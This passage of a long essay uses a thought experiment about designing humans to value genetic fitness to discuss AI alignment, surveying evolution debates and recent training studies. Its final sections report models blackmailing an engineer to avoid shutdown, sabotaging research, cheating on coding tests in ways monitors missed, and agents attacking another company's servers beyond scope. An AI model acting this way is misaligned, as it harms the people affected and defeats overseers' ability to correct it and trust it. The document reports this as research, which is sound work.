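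Carlsmith notes that the writer Holden Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem". Lear asked his daughters how much they loved him just before he divided his kingdom between them, so the two who wanted land had reason to exaggerate. Carlsmith thinks such pretence would be especially hard to detect from behaviour alone, without other evidence such as a way to see what an AI system is thinking.

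The superintelligent designer has that kind of evidence because it understands how its people's brains work. It needs to know whether Clara would still choose to have a child if fitness no longer helped her movement. Finding that she thinks about fitness when she makes that choice would not be enough, since she uses the concept all the time to plan for the movement.

Psychologists have used a simple version of this test on rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The rats later pressed the lever less, even though no pellets came out during the test. This suggests they had been pressing it to get the pellets and not just out of habit.

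The designer could do something similar inside Clara's brain by briefly silencing the neural connections that represent her movement, leaving her idea of fitness intact, and offering her the fifty donor children again. Her interest should disappear, while the same procedure would not affect Anna's. Neuroscientists can already silence chosen groups of neurons in mice with light, though finding the neurons for a political ideal would be far harder. The designer could also predict what Clara would do if she were certain that nobody would ever know, without convincing her of it.

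Some people would give a mixed result. If a woman valued both the movement and her fitness, the procedure would weaken her interest without removing it. The designer would then have to find out which she chose when the two conflicted, since its specification allows other goals as long as fitness comes first.

### Keeping the goal for many generations

Suppose the designer has made a generation of people like Anna. A goal that depends only on upbringing could disappear as quickly as the Hutterites' large families did. A goal that depends on the genome should last longer, but every child has about 70 new single-letter mutations, and some of these will damage the machinery that makes people value fitness.

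Nobody knows how much of the genome that machinery would need. If it took up 7.5 megabytes, or 30 million letters, it would be 1% of the genome, and the average child would have 0.7 new mutations in it. Suppose one in a hundred of these mutations stops a person from valuing fitness, even if the copy from the other parent still works. About 0.7% of children in each generation would then have a new mutation of this kind. If these mutations had no effect on reproduction, about half the population would have lost the goal after 100 generations.

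Selection would slow this down. If people without the goal had only a third as many children as everyone else, the share without it would settle at about 1%. Selection on fertility is much weaker today. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genetic differences account for only about 15% of the variation in fertility. Among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, family size was almost unrelated to the size of the families the spouses grew up in, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.07, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. But a genetic change that turned Anna into an ordinary modern woman would affect her number of children much more than the genetic differences between those couples affected theirs.

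A mutation that turned Anna into Beth would be harder to remove. Beth does nearly as well in ordinary circumstances, so if the mutation reduced her number of descendants by only 5% and arose equally often, about 14% of people would have it. One that turned Anna into Clara might not reduce the number at all. Selection preserves the goal only to the extent that people who hold it leave more descendants than people who don't.

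The designer could add spare copies of the machinery, but that would only delay the problem. While one copy works, damage to another doesn't affect how many children a person has, so selection doesn't remove the damage and the spares decay. A better plan would be to improve the cell's own DNA repair and make an embryo's early development depend on the same sequences, so that embryos with serious damage would not survive. With damage in 0.7% of embryos, far fewer pregnancies would be lost this way than already end in miscarriage.

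Recombination shuffles the parents' variants in each generation. This does no harm if everyone has the same version of the machinery, but it becomes a problem when the designer's people marry outsiders. Suppose the design needs one copy of each of 20 genes on 20 different chromosomes. The child of a designed parent and an outsider inherits all 20, but if that child also marries an outsider, each of their children has about a one in a million chance of inheriting the full set. The designer could keep the genes together in one block on a single chromosome. In ruffs, a wading bird, an inverted stretch of chromosome naturally keeps together the genes for a male's whole way of courting.

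People can also change their goals by thinking about them. Anna wouldn't deliberately stop valuing fitness, for example by taking a drug, if that would leave her with fewer descendants. She is more likely to lose the goal by mistake, for instance by deciding that all life is her family. The dreams about imaginary family trees could guard against this if they continued into adulthood and kept correcting her idea of a relative. But because she values fitness, she would take a drug that stopped her valuing it if this led to more descendants, perhaps by making her capable of a love that her husband could trust.

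If Anna edits her children's genomes, she faces the conflict between parent and offspring that Robert Trivers described in 1974. Suppose her daughter can either have one more child of her own or help her brother have 1.5 more on average. Her brother's children are half as closely related to her as her own, so she counts his extra children as ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 of her own and has her own child instead. Anna is equally related to all her grandchildren and would prefer 1.5 of them to one. If Anna could edit her daughter's goals before birth, she would make her daughter value nieces and nephews as much as her own children.

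So Anna would alter the goal in the next generation because she has it herself. The designer could prevent this by giving people a horror of tampering with these genes, but anyone who then refused an edit that would have brought her more grandchildren would be putting that horror ahead of her own fitness.

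## Arguments that the task is easy, and the replies

Most of the designs so far failed, and the most promising one, which trains children's brains with dreams about family trees, is conjecture. Some people in the debate think this record makes the task look harder than it is. They point to what breeders have done with animals, the large number of humans alive, the abstract causes people already serve, and how much a superintelligence could foresee.

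### Breeders get what they select for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI because people can shape the training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), people would quite likely have both traits across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

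Christiano says he states most of the essay's disagreements without argument. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else was "pretty uncertain" about this one. But a famous experiment supports Christiano's view.

In the late 1950s, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, put a hand into each fox's cage, and bred from those that reacted with the least fear. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. Foxes in this class whimpered for attention and licked their handlers, as dogs do. Belyaev and Trut achieved this without knowing which genes to change.

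However, farmers had been breeding these foxes for decades before Belyaev began his experiment. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur industry, sent 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928, and a photograph from 1922 shows him holding a fox in his arms. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev selected among differences that already existed, which would explain why the foxes changed so quickly. Trut disputes this. She told Science News, in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, that more than 90% of the fur-farm foxes were very fearful or aggressive.

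Much of the controversy is about whether selection for tameness also produces floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Lord and colleagues found white patches in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but no evidence that tamer foxes were more likely to have them. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls Lord and colleagues' criteria for such traits too restrictive. Zeder's *Straw Foxes* (2020) also objects to their evaluation. The designer can ignore this dispute, since nobody denies that the foxes became tamer.

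The existing differences matter more. Breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change:

change per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

Heritability here is the share of variation among animals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. If foxes average 2 on a ten-point scale of tameness, the chosen parents average 5, and heritability is one third, the pups will average 3. But if every fox scores 0, the chosen parents score 0 too, and nothing changes until a useful mutation appears.

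Other animals fit this pattern, although they differ in many ways besides their starting point. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which dogs changed within three generations when the founders were already nervous, the trait in question. Belyaev's own experiment with rats that had lived close to people produced significant changes within 13 generations. He also tried river otters from a wild population unused to people, but few bred successfully in captivity, and the experiment ended.

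As far as anyone knows, nobody values inclusive fitness above everything else. A breeder would therefore have to select people for their behaviour, which has several causes. Suppose the breeder scores people on how much they do to have descendants, and two independent motives, fondness for babies and concern for fitness, add to the score. If inherited differences in fondness are typically ten times as large as those in concern for fitness, selection on the score will increase fondness 100 times as fast. This is because each motive responds in proportion to its variance, which is the square of the typical difference.

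A good breeder would notice this and add tests, such as offering fifty donor children, which has little appeal for people who simply love babies. But women like Clara, who wants descendants for the sake of her political movement, could still pass.

Friendliness is easier because people mostly want friendly behaviour. If a man is kind and accepts correction in every situation, his neighbours have little reason to care whether he values kindness for its own sake. Christiano's programme also has friendly people running it from the start. If women like Clara ran a programme to breed for fitness, they would have a reason to choose children who might join the movement.

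So breeding could probably produce people who have very many descendants in a wide range of conditions. The foxes are poor evidence that it could also give people a new abstract goal, because a fox can become tame without having any concept of a person's welfare. According to Lord and colleagues, the selected foxes differ from the others in when their pups form social bonds, which suggests that breeding adjusted a mechanism foxes already had.

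### Has evolution nearly succeeded already?

Jacob Cannell thinks the objection that humans don't consciously pursue fitness is about a detail of evolution's solution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he writes that "all that matters is the score", and humans score far above a typical great ape species by his count of gene copies.

Cannell attributes this success to the many layers of human motivation. Hunger, lust, love of children and pride in a family line each fail in many people, but a species can survive that. If four such drives each failed independently in 30% of people, all four would fail in fewer than 1%. Cannell also thinks that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, and gives the old nobility's talk of bloodlines as an example. If the other drives failed too often, the genes of people who consciously pursue fitness would become more common.

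He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, perhaps built by dinosaurs or relatives of the elephant. A commenter under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have increased their fitness far more than any other animal on Earth, because of their intelligence.

The absence of ruins from earlier species is weak evidence that intelligence is not dangerous, because there would also be no ruins if no earlier species became intelligent enough to build cities. Humans are the only case we know of, and they have had modern contraception for less than a century.

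The larger problem is that the number of copies doesn't show what anyone wants, since cattle and chickens do well by similar measures without any concept of fitness. One of Cannell's commenters suggested measuring success by a species' total body mass, and noted that only cattle then beat humans, because people breed them for food. Chickens outnumber both, with more than 20 billion alive at any time.

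Even the growth of the human population required very little from the average couple. Suppose there were 5 million people 12,000 years ago and there are 8 billion now, a 1,600-fold increase over about 480 generations. The growth per generation is

1,600^(1/480) ≈ 1.0155

so the average couple had about 2.03 children who survived to reproduce. People who wanted nothing but descendants might not have done much better, since famine and disease limited everyone's numbers. The population would therefore have grown in much the same way whether or not people valued fitness.

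We can learn more from what people do when food is plentiful and they can choose. Many then have one or two children, know they could have more, and never consider donating eggs or sperm. Another of Cannell's commenters accused him of choosing the target afterwards, by looking at an extreme result of a long search and deciding that the search had been for that result all along.

Neither nobles' concern for their bloodlines nor parental love shows that people value fitness. Families that adopted heirs evidently cared about the name. A commenter on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* pointed out that evolution may have made parents care about their children because this increased fitness, but that doesn't make fitness the parents' reason for caring.

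Cannell's argument shows that a designer who wanted only a large human population could leave people's motives much as they are. Overlapping ordinary drives have kept the species going through ice ages and plagues. But the superintelligent designer wants people to value fitness for its own sake, so a large population of people who don't would still be a failure.

### People already care about abstract things

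People have died for justice, for their country and for God. Some utilitarians give much of their income to strangers to increase the total well-being in the world, a quantity that nobody can see or measure exactly. Inclusive fitness is no more abstract than that and is easier to calculate. If ordinary human brains can value total well-being for its own sake, valuing fitness that way should be no harder.

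People's values can also survive large changes in how they understand the world. A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* observed that children stay excited about animals after learning that animals are made of cells, and that physicists still love their families after learning to describe them with quantum mechanics. This is encouraging for the designer, because the people it designs must keep caring about their relatives' reproduction as their understanding of heredity changes.

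In his 2024 post, Barnett rejected this kind of argument as "drawing the target around the arrow". People are bound to end up valuing something, so the fact that they hold some abstract values does not show that it would be easy to give them another one chosen in advance.

Suppose each person comes to value one of a million abstract causes, all equally likely. Everyone then has an abstract value, but only one person in a million has the one the designer wants. Real causes are not equally likely, since people learn them from those around them, but this doesn't help with a cause that nobody yet holds.

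Barnett's objection is much weaker for values that appear in nearly every society. Parents in Peru and Norway love their children, although their brains developed separately and their genes contain no description of any particular child. The same result recurs across billions of people, so genes evidently direct people towards some specific things in the outside world.

However, the things that genes reliably direct people towards usually come with something an infant or a parent can sense, such as a face or a newborn's cry. The abstract causes people care about vary much more with upbringing. A girl born in Kyoto and adopted in Cairo will probably love her children, as she would have in Kyoto, but will probably have a different religion. Barnett's objection therefore applies best to the abstract values that the argument relies on.

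Two commenters on Christiano's essay made a similar distinction. They agreed that people reliably come to care about particular kinds of things in the outside world, but said this doesn't show that anyone can choose something in advance and make people care about it. One described the missing ability as steering a mind towards dogs, rocks or cheese wheels at will.

The same commenter explained why selection could not have steered people towards valuing fitness. On his theory, values form when a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Someone who never thinks about inclusive fitness can't have those thoughts strengthened, so she can't come to value it. A mutation would have had to make our ancestors think about fitness at the right moments, long before anyone had the concept.

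If this theory is right, the designer has to make children think about fitness early and often, and reward the right thoughts. The innate dreams about family trees could do this. The existence of utilitarians and martyrs is a good reason to expect a brain could hold the resulting goal, but it doesn't help the designer choose which concept the reward attaches to.

### What can foresight do?

Most of the failures described so far resulted from a lack of foresight. Natural selection could not prepare humans for the contraceptive implant before it existed, and Barnett's god would not know what his people were going to invent. A superintelligent designer would know far more about what its people would invent, because they would be much less intelligent than it is. It could also simulate the people each genome would produce, watch how they live, and revise the genome before making anyone. On this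 view, the designer could keep revising until nothing goes wrong.

In this argument, the designer can predict what will happen, write the genome and control people's environment. The table shows what would stay hard if the designer lacked one of these powers.

| Missing power | What the designer could still do | What would stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Write any genome and arrange any upbringing | Testing each design takes a real generation, and people like Clara may pass |
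| Control of the genome | Choose who has children together, and plan each child's upbringing in detail | The goal must come from learning or from variants people already carry |
| Control of the environment | Choose a genome that works in most of the worlds it foresees | Some children will miss experiences that the design relies on, and adults will change the world |

A designer that could predict how its designs would turn out could reject a bad one before anyone was born. Without prediction, it would have to learn from its mistakes. If it took 50 years to see how a design's first people grew up and raised their families, the designer could test only 20 designs, one after another, in a thousand years.

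Prediction would also make the harshest test usable. The designer could offer to replace a simulated Clara with a perfect fitness optimiser, and always honour the offer. Clara would have no record of false offers to suggest that this one was false, so she should refuse, while a simulated Anna, who values fitness, should accept. If Clara guessed that she was in a simulation, she might accept because her real movement would lose nothing. The designer could prevent this by simulating people who have never heard of such tests.

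It is less clear that foresight would make the simple drives work. The couple who valued an unplanned child at −40 units gained almost 34 units from using an implant, so they would use any equally reliable method whose drawbacks, including expense, trouble and disgust, added up to less than that. The designer would have to keep making methods repulsive, each time predicting what people with the new genome would invent instead, until every remaining method had drawbacks greater than 34 units. A couple who valued another child at +40 would have no reason to look for contraception.

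The designer may also be unable to predict exactly what people will invent. A man releases roughly 200 million sperm at a time, so a small change in when a couple has sex can lead to a different child, and perhaps a different inventor. A superintelligence might still foresee most possible inventions, but it would have to prepare people for all of them without knowing which they would encounter. This is another reason to give people the goal itself.

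Simulation has a similar limit. If the designer simulates a million lives and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 24,000 failures among 8 billion people. The estimate also applies only to the simulated conditions. The designer could do better by understanding why the design works, rather than only counting successes.

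A designer with foresight but no control of the genome would be an extraordinarily good teacher and matchmaker. It could know which story would impress a particular child, and when to tell it. Perhaps some ordinary people would come to value fitness for its own sake with such a teacher, since some people already adopt very demanding ideals. But their children would have to learn the goal again, so the designer could never stop intervening.

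Control of the environment can make a poor design look successful. If the designer kept contraception out of the world, the ordinary sex drive would produce large families. If it also kept out sperm banks and adoption, people would rarely have to choose between fitness and what they really wanted. But they would value fitness no more than people do now. The designer would do better to use this control to give every child the family life and education that an innate pointer to fitness needs.

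Even with all three powers, the designer has to think of a good genome. A genome of 3 billion letters, each one of four, has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible versions, far too many to simulate one by one. The designer could start from an ordinary human genome and keep any change that brought the simulated people closer to valuing fitness, but this works only if there are partial successes along the way. Otherwise the designer has to understand how genes build motives well enough to plan the whole mechanism. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) say in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that human engineers already have this advantage over evolution, because they can start from a goal and work out the steps that lead to it.

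Superior intelligence makes the designer much more likely to succeed if a suitable genome exists, and lets it recognise one when it finds it, but can't guarantee that one exists. The reasons to expect one are that people can already hold abstract goals and that brains can already attach innate drives to things they learn.

### Why hasn't selection already made the change?

Soares remarks that evolution would already have made any small psychological change that greatly increased fitness. More broadly, if valuing fitness is such a good way to have descendants, why don't people already do it?

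In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed improvement to human beings, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They suggest three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed since our ancestors' time, selection may have been unable to produce the change, or the change may serve an aim that selection did not favour. All three could explain why people don't value fitness for its own sake.

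Our ancestors had less food to spare for thinking. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60% of metabolism. If an adult uses 2,500 calories a day, her brain uses about 500. If reasoning about fitness required 10% more, the extra 50 calories could matter in a famine, but today a slice of bread would more than supply them. Mistakes were also more likely before people had books and science. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* thinks that a human who explicitly maximised fitness would have done worse for most of our evolution, because limited brainpower made mistakes too likely.

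Selection might also have been unable to build the goal even when it would have helped. Suppose the simplest mechanism needs 20 changes to the genome, and none of them is useful without the others. If each has a one in 100 million chance of arising in a given birth, the chance that all 20 arise together is 1 in 10^160. The changes could instead build up over many generations, but selection would not preserve the early ones, whereas the designer can make all 20 at once.

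The last answer is that selection favours a motive only if it increases reproduction. If a forager who valued fitness reproduced only as well as one with ordinary drives, selection would not have spread a mutation that turned one into the other, however simple it was. The designer wants this change even if it gives nobody more descendants.

Soares's remark is also about psychologically small changes, but selection works through changes to genes, and a change can be small in one sense and large in the other. Moving fitness to the top of a person's priorities sounds like a small change, but it may require a lot of new genetic machinery because fitness isn't already one of those priorities. Conversely, a change to a single gene can alter someone's whole personality.

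The small-change argument works best against designs that only strengthen or weaken the drives people already have. Genes that affect the strength of hunger, lust or parental love have varied for millions of years, so selection has probably set these drives close to the best levels for our ancestors' way of life. The designer could still adjust them for modern conditions, but a large improvement that works everywhere would probably need something new. The people it designs must also be as intelligent as we are, and the more of the brain's development the designer rewrites, the less it can rely on mechanisms that selection has already tested.

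## What the thought experiment implies for training AI systems

Most people who write about this thought experiment use it to argue about AI. Natural selection favoured fitness for billions of years and produced people who want other things, so a company that trains an AI to be honest and helpful may also get one that wants other things. But AI developers differ from natural selection in several ways, and from the superintelligent designer too.

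A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

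| | Natural selection | The superintelligent designer | People training an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they adjust | Genomes, by keeping variants that reproduced | The genome, and perhaps people's upbringing | The weights, the training text and the rewards |
| Order of goals and concepts | Drives came long before the concept of fitness | The genome holds a pointer to a concept the child learns later | Usually concepts first, then goals |
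| Chances to correct a mistake | One small change per generation | Any number of simulated lives | Many, during training and between models |
| Which side is more intelligent | Selection has no intelligence | The designer, by far | People in some ways and the AI in others; later, perhaps the AI in every way |

The designer understands the brain completely but can only shape it indirectly, through instructions for growing and teaching it. Developers can change an AI system's weights directly, but nobody knows what most individual weights do, so they adjust them according to the system's score rather than a plan.

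The order in which a model learns things also helps developers. The designer had to attach motivation to an idea that each child would learn only years later. A language model learns about Hamilton's rule before developers train it to behave in a particular way, so they can state a goal in words and reward the model for acting on it. Still, a model that can explain a goal may not pursue it, just as a biologist can teach Hamilton's rule without valuing their own inclusive fitness.

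### Did evolution ever reward anyone for fitness?

Quintin Pope thinks that humans' indifference to fitness is no evidence about AI. Selection shaped the brain's learning rule and its innate rewards, and each brain then learned from those rewards for a lifetime. A boy's brain rewards him for eating a ripe fig, but when his aunt has a baby because of his help, no part of his brain works out the effect on his fitness and rewards him for it. Pope calculates that even at two learning steps a second, a brain takes about 1.2 billion steps in 20 years before selection slightly changes the mix of genes. On this view, nothing ever trained people to value fitness, so they don't. Developers, in contrast, reward an AI for the behaviour they want.

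Pope also rejects the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. A forager and an office worker have similar genomes but learned from different experiences, so he counts them as two separate training runs. The difference between them doesn't show how one trained mind changes when its circumstances do.

Pope compares repeating evolution's failure in AI training to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. He says developers would have to deliberately build a second learner inside the AI and give it a reward that left out human values. They would also have to let it do billions of times more learning than the outer training process, and never supervise it.

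Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, doubts that all of these conditions are necessary. A second learner that arose by accident could do as much harm as one built on purpose. It would only have to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not billions of times more powerful. Supervision can also be present and still fail. For example, reproduction has always limited culture to some extent, which is why celibate religious communities stayed small, but culture now changes much faster and more people belong to cultures with few children.

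Pope's point about separate training runs doesn't reassure Mowshowitz either. If similar genomes produce such different people in different surroundings, an AI's goals may depend heavily on the details of its training, and developers change those details with every new model.

Mowshowitz also imagines a history in which civilisation developed slowly and most people consciously worked to increase their fitness. In that case, it would seem crazy not to change our expectations about AI at all. What actually happened must therefore affect our expectations too.

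Pope replied in the comments that an observation supports a theory only if it would be less likely were the theory false. He thinks evolution would have produced much the same result whether or not AI training is dangerous. Even if every learning system did what its rewards taught it, modern people would behave very differently from their ancestors, because their experiences are so different.

Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory that trained systems usually acquire goals their trainers didn't intend. She thinks that if the theory is true, there is a 99% chance that evolution would produce people who don't value fitness. If she puts the chance at 95% when the theory is false, learning that people don't value fitness raises her confidence in the theory to only 51%. If she puts it at 50%, her confidence rises to 66%. Pope and Mowshowitz disagree largely about how likely this outcome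 would be if the theory were false. Pope's high estimate seems closer to the truth, because selection had no way to reward thoughts about fitness before anyone could have them, but Mowshowitz is right that the evidence isn't quite worthless.

The superintelligent designer could supply the reward that natural selection didn't provide. If children dreamed about imaginary families and their brains rewarded correct judgements about fitness, their upbringing would be more like AI training than ours was. We could learn more about AI from such people than from actual humans.

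### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the brain circuits that might link drives to learned ideas, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) compares the human genome to the code that programmers write to train an AI, and learning within a lifetime to the training itself. He then replaces evolution with Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness.

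Ev gives people a brain that can learn about the world, then adds innate drives, each for a sensible reason. Pain teaches people to avoid injuries, and a taste for sugar leads them to good food. She tests her humans in Africa and adjusts the design until each person's fitness is about as high as it can be, given how everyone else behaves, and then leaves them alone.

When Ev returns in 2025, some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. She made people enjoy novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but many now stay home and get it from video games. Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

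Ev's drives produced the right behaviour in Africa even though no human had fitness as a goal. The missing goal did little harm until people could transform their surroundings. In Byrnes's comparison, Ev's 100,000-year absence stands for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves and invent technology without people understanding or approving each step. Developers may then be as surprised as Ev was, even if they designed every reward.

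Unlike Barnett's god, Ev can design a brain, but she has far less foresight than the superintelligent designer. One objection is that she isn't very bright, since she could have predicted many of the outcomes that surprised her. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better, but he expects some to reason poorly about the rewards they choose. He adds that ice cream is much easier to predict once it exists.

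Ev's absence is a bigger difference. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) uses the word "slack" for the room a learner has to develop before anyone corrects it, and Ev allows an enormous amount. Developers, by contrast, can test an AI in a closed environment, examine its internal activity and keep watching it after release. Byrnes thinks supervision after release could make a large difference, but he is less hopeful about testing beforehand. He points out that he can't say what humanity will be like in the future, even though he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind directly.

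A commenter replied that language models receive a far more detailed description of what people want than Ev's humans did. The models have learned from millions of personal stories, court judgments and philosophy books, while Ev supplied a few crude drives. Byrnes answered that his concern is with AI that keeps learning and finding new options on its own. He thought no AI released by then did much of this, so the good behaviour of those models couldn't settle the question.

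Developers could also make a learned concept the AI's explicit goal. Ev's failure is not evidence about whether this would work, because she gave people drives and never fixed a learned concept as their goal. Byrnes leans pessimistic about this approach too, though without much certainty, partly because the goal would have to survive every later change in the AI's ideas. The designer faces a similar problem when the girl studies genetics and reorganises her idea of a relative.

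### Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct

Researchers have begun to give language models goals that they have chosen and described in writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its description of Claude's intended values and character a constitution. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model not to misbehave in this way.

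The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI turns down a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI turns down the temptation and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
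| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because the AI in them only talks to someone else about a dilemma, while in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act. The improvement therefore can't come just from copying refusals in nearly identical situations. Training on examples close to the tests also made the tests less useful for finding problems, because it lowered the measured misconduct without improving behaviour elsewhere as much.

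Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through further RL. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

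These results show that training on descriptions and reasons can change how a model behaves in situations the training didn't cover. They don't show that the model values honesty for its own sake, because a model that was good at playing an honest character might behave the same way. There are some signs that the model differs from the character. After the training, the model answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. An earlier Claude model also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

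### A taste for six kinds of cheese

Honesty is an awkward goal to study because many models are already fairly honest. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion weights, a constitution with five rules. The first four required the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, and favour America. The fifth required it to prefer six cheeses common in the United States to six European ones, a goal that hardly any model would have without special training.

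The researchers first trained the model on documents that described the rules, then on answers that followed them. Finally, another AI judged the model's answers against the constitution, and the researchers used RL to reward the model for following the rules. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model had rarely done. Researchers can now steer a language model's choices between cheeses, although one commenter in the argument over Christiano's breeding analogy had doubted that anyone could steer a mind towards something like cheese wheels at will.

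Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. The first gave the rules without reasons, the second said they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified the other four rules by America's interests. When asked to explain their choices, models trained on the second version cited the constitution, and models trained on the third cited benefits to America. So models can make the same choice and give different reasons, like Carlsmith's three kinds of people who all have many children.

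A model trained on the American version has learned to describe cheese as an instrumental goal. But it may not choose the cheese for that reason, since it could have learned the choice and the explanation separately. To find out, a tester would need cases where choosing the listed cheese would harm America. Even if the model then chose the other cheese, its concern for America might serve some further goal or be part of the character it had learned to play.

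Researchers can also shape a model's values before it has learned most of its concepts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested value training that began with the first text the models processed. Another AI used the constitution to identify which of 16 values should rank high or low. The priorities of two models trained this way agreed with that ranking 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28–32% for models trained by other methods. The comparison is rough because the 16 values did not fit the constitution neatly. But it suggests that developers may do better if they start value training before a model has finished learning about the world. The designer has the same reason to make children think about fitness early.

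### What happens when the reward is wrong

An AI can learn to get a high score without doing the task, much as people learn to eat sweets that do nothing for their fitness. Researchers call this reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a model to follow a constitution would prevent it. They ran RL on the original gpt-oss-20b and on models trained this way, using programming tasks where cheating could earn the reward.

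The researchers measured cheating with new tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after the RL. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat too, although one of their five rules forbade it. Adding rewards for following the constitution during the same RL did not reduce the cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's.

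The constitution still had some effect. On a set of written tasks unlike the programming ones, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model. One of these tasks asked for a thank-you note and scored it by counting words such as "grateful". The lower rate of cheating makes it unlikely that the models had developed a general desire for high scores that outweighed everything else. They may have learned a habit that applied mainly to programming. The experiment shows that a flawed reward can produce behaviour that developers had explicitly trained against, but it doesn't show that the model wants the reward for its own sake.

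In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used RL to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After this training, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The training weakened the models' obedience to the rules more than it changed what they said about them. If the designer gave people a rule about fitness but rewarded them for breaking it, they might likewise keep the rule and find clever reasons why it didn't cover the case at hand.

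Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may have contributed to recent incidents outside the laboratory. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, so their more encouraging result is compatible with this one. A chosen goal seems to last when later rewards are consistent with it, but at least some of the behaviour the goal was meant to produce can disappear when they aren't.

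### When the trainer is the less intelligent side

The superintelligent designer could identify Clara, who pursued fitness for the sake of her political movement, by silencing the connections that represented the movement. Developers have a much cruder method. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) used a model's internal activity to read which of two conflicting values, such as honesty and helpfulness, it was favouring. Across five models, the average scores for these readings were between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, given one case where a model favoured honesty and one where it favoured helpfulness, the readings would put the two in the right order three times out of four.

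Che and Wu also changed the internal activity of one model, which shifted its choices in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values they tested. Reading and steering a preference between two named values is useful, but it doesn't show whether either value serves a further goal, as fitness did for Clara.

Developers might compensate for their own limits by using AI to train AI. Anthropic has had AI agents work on correcting 10 kinds of alignment failure, and describes the results as early positive signals. It did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive RL on other tasks. If the agents become more capable than the people who check them, those people will also have to know the agents' goals, just as Christiano's breeding programme needs friendly breeders.

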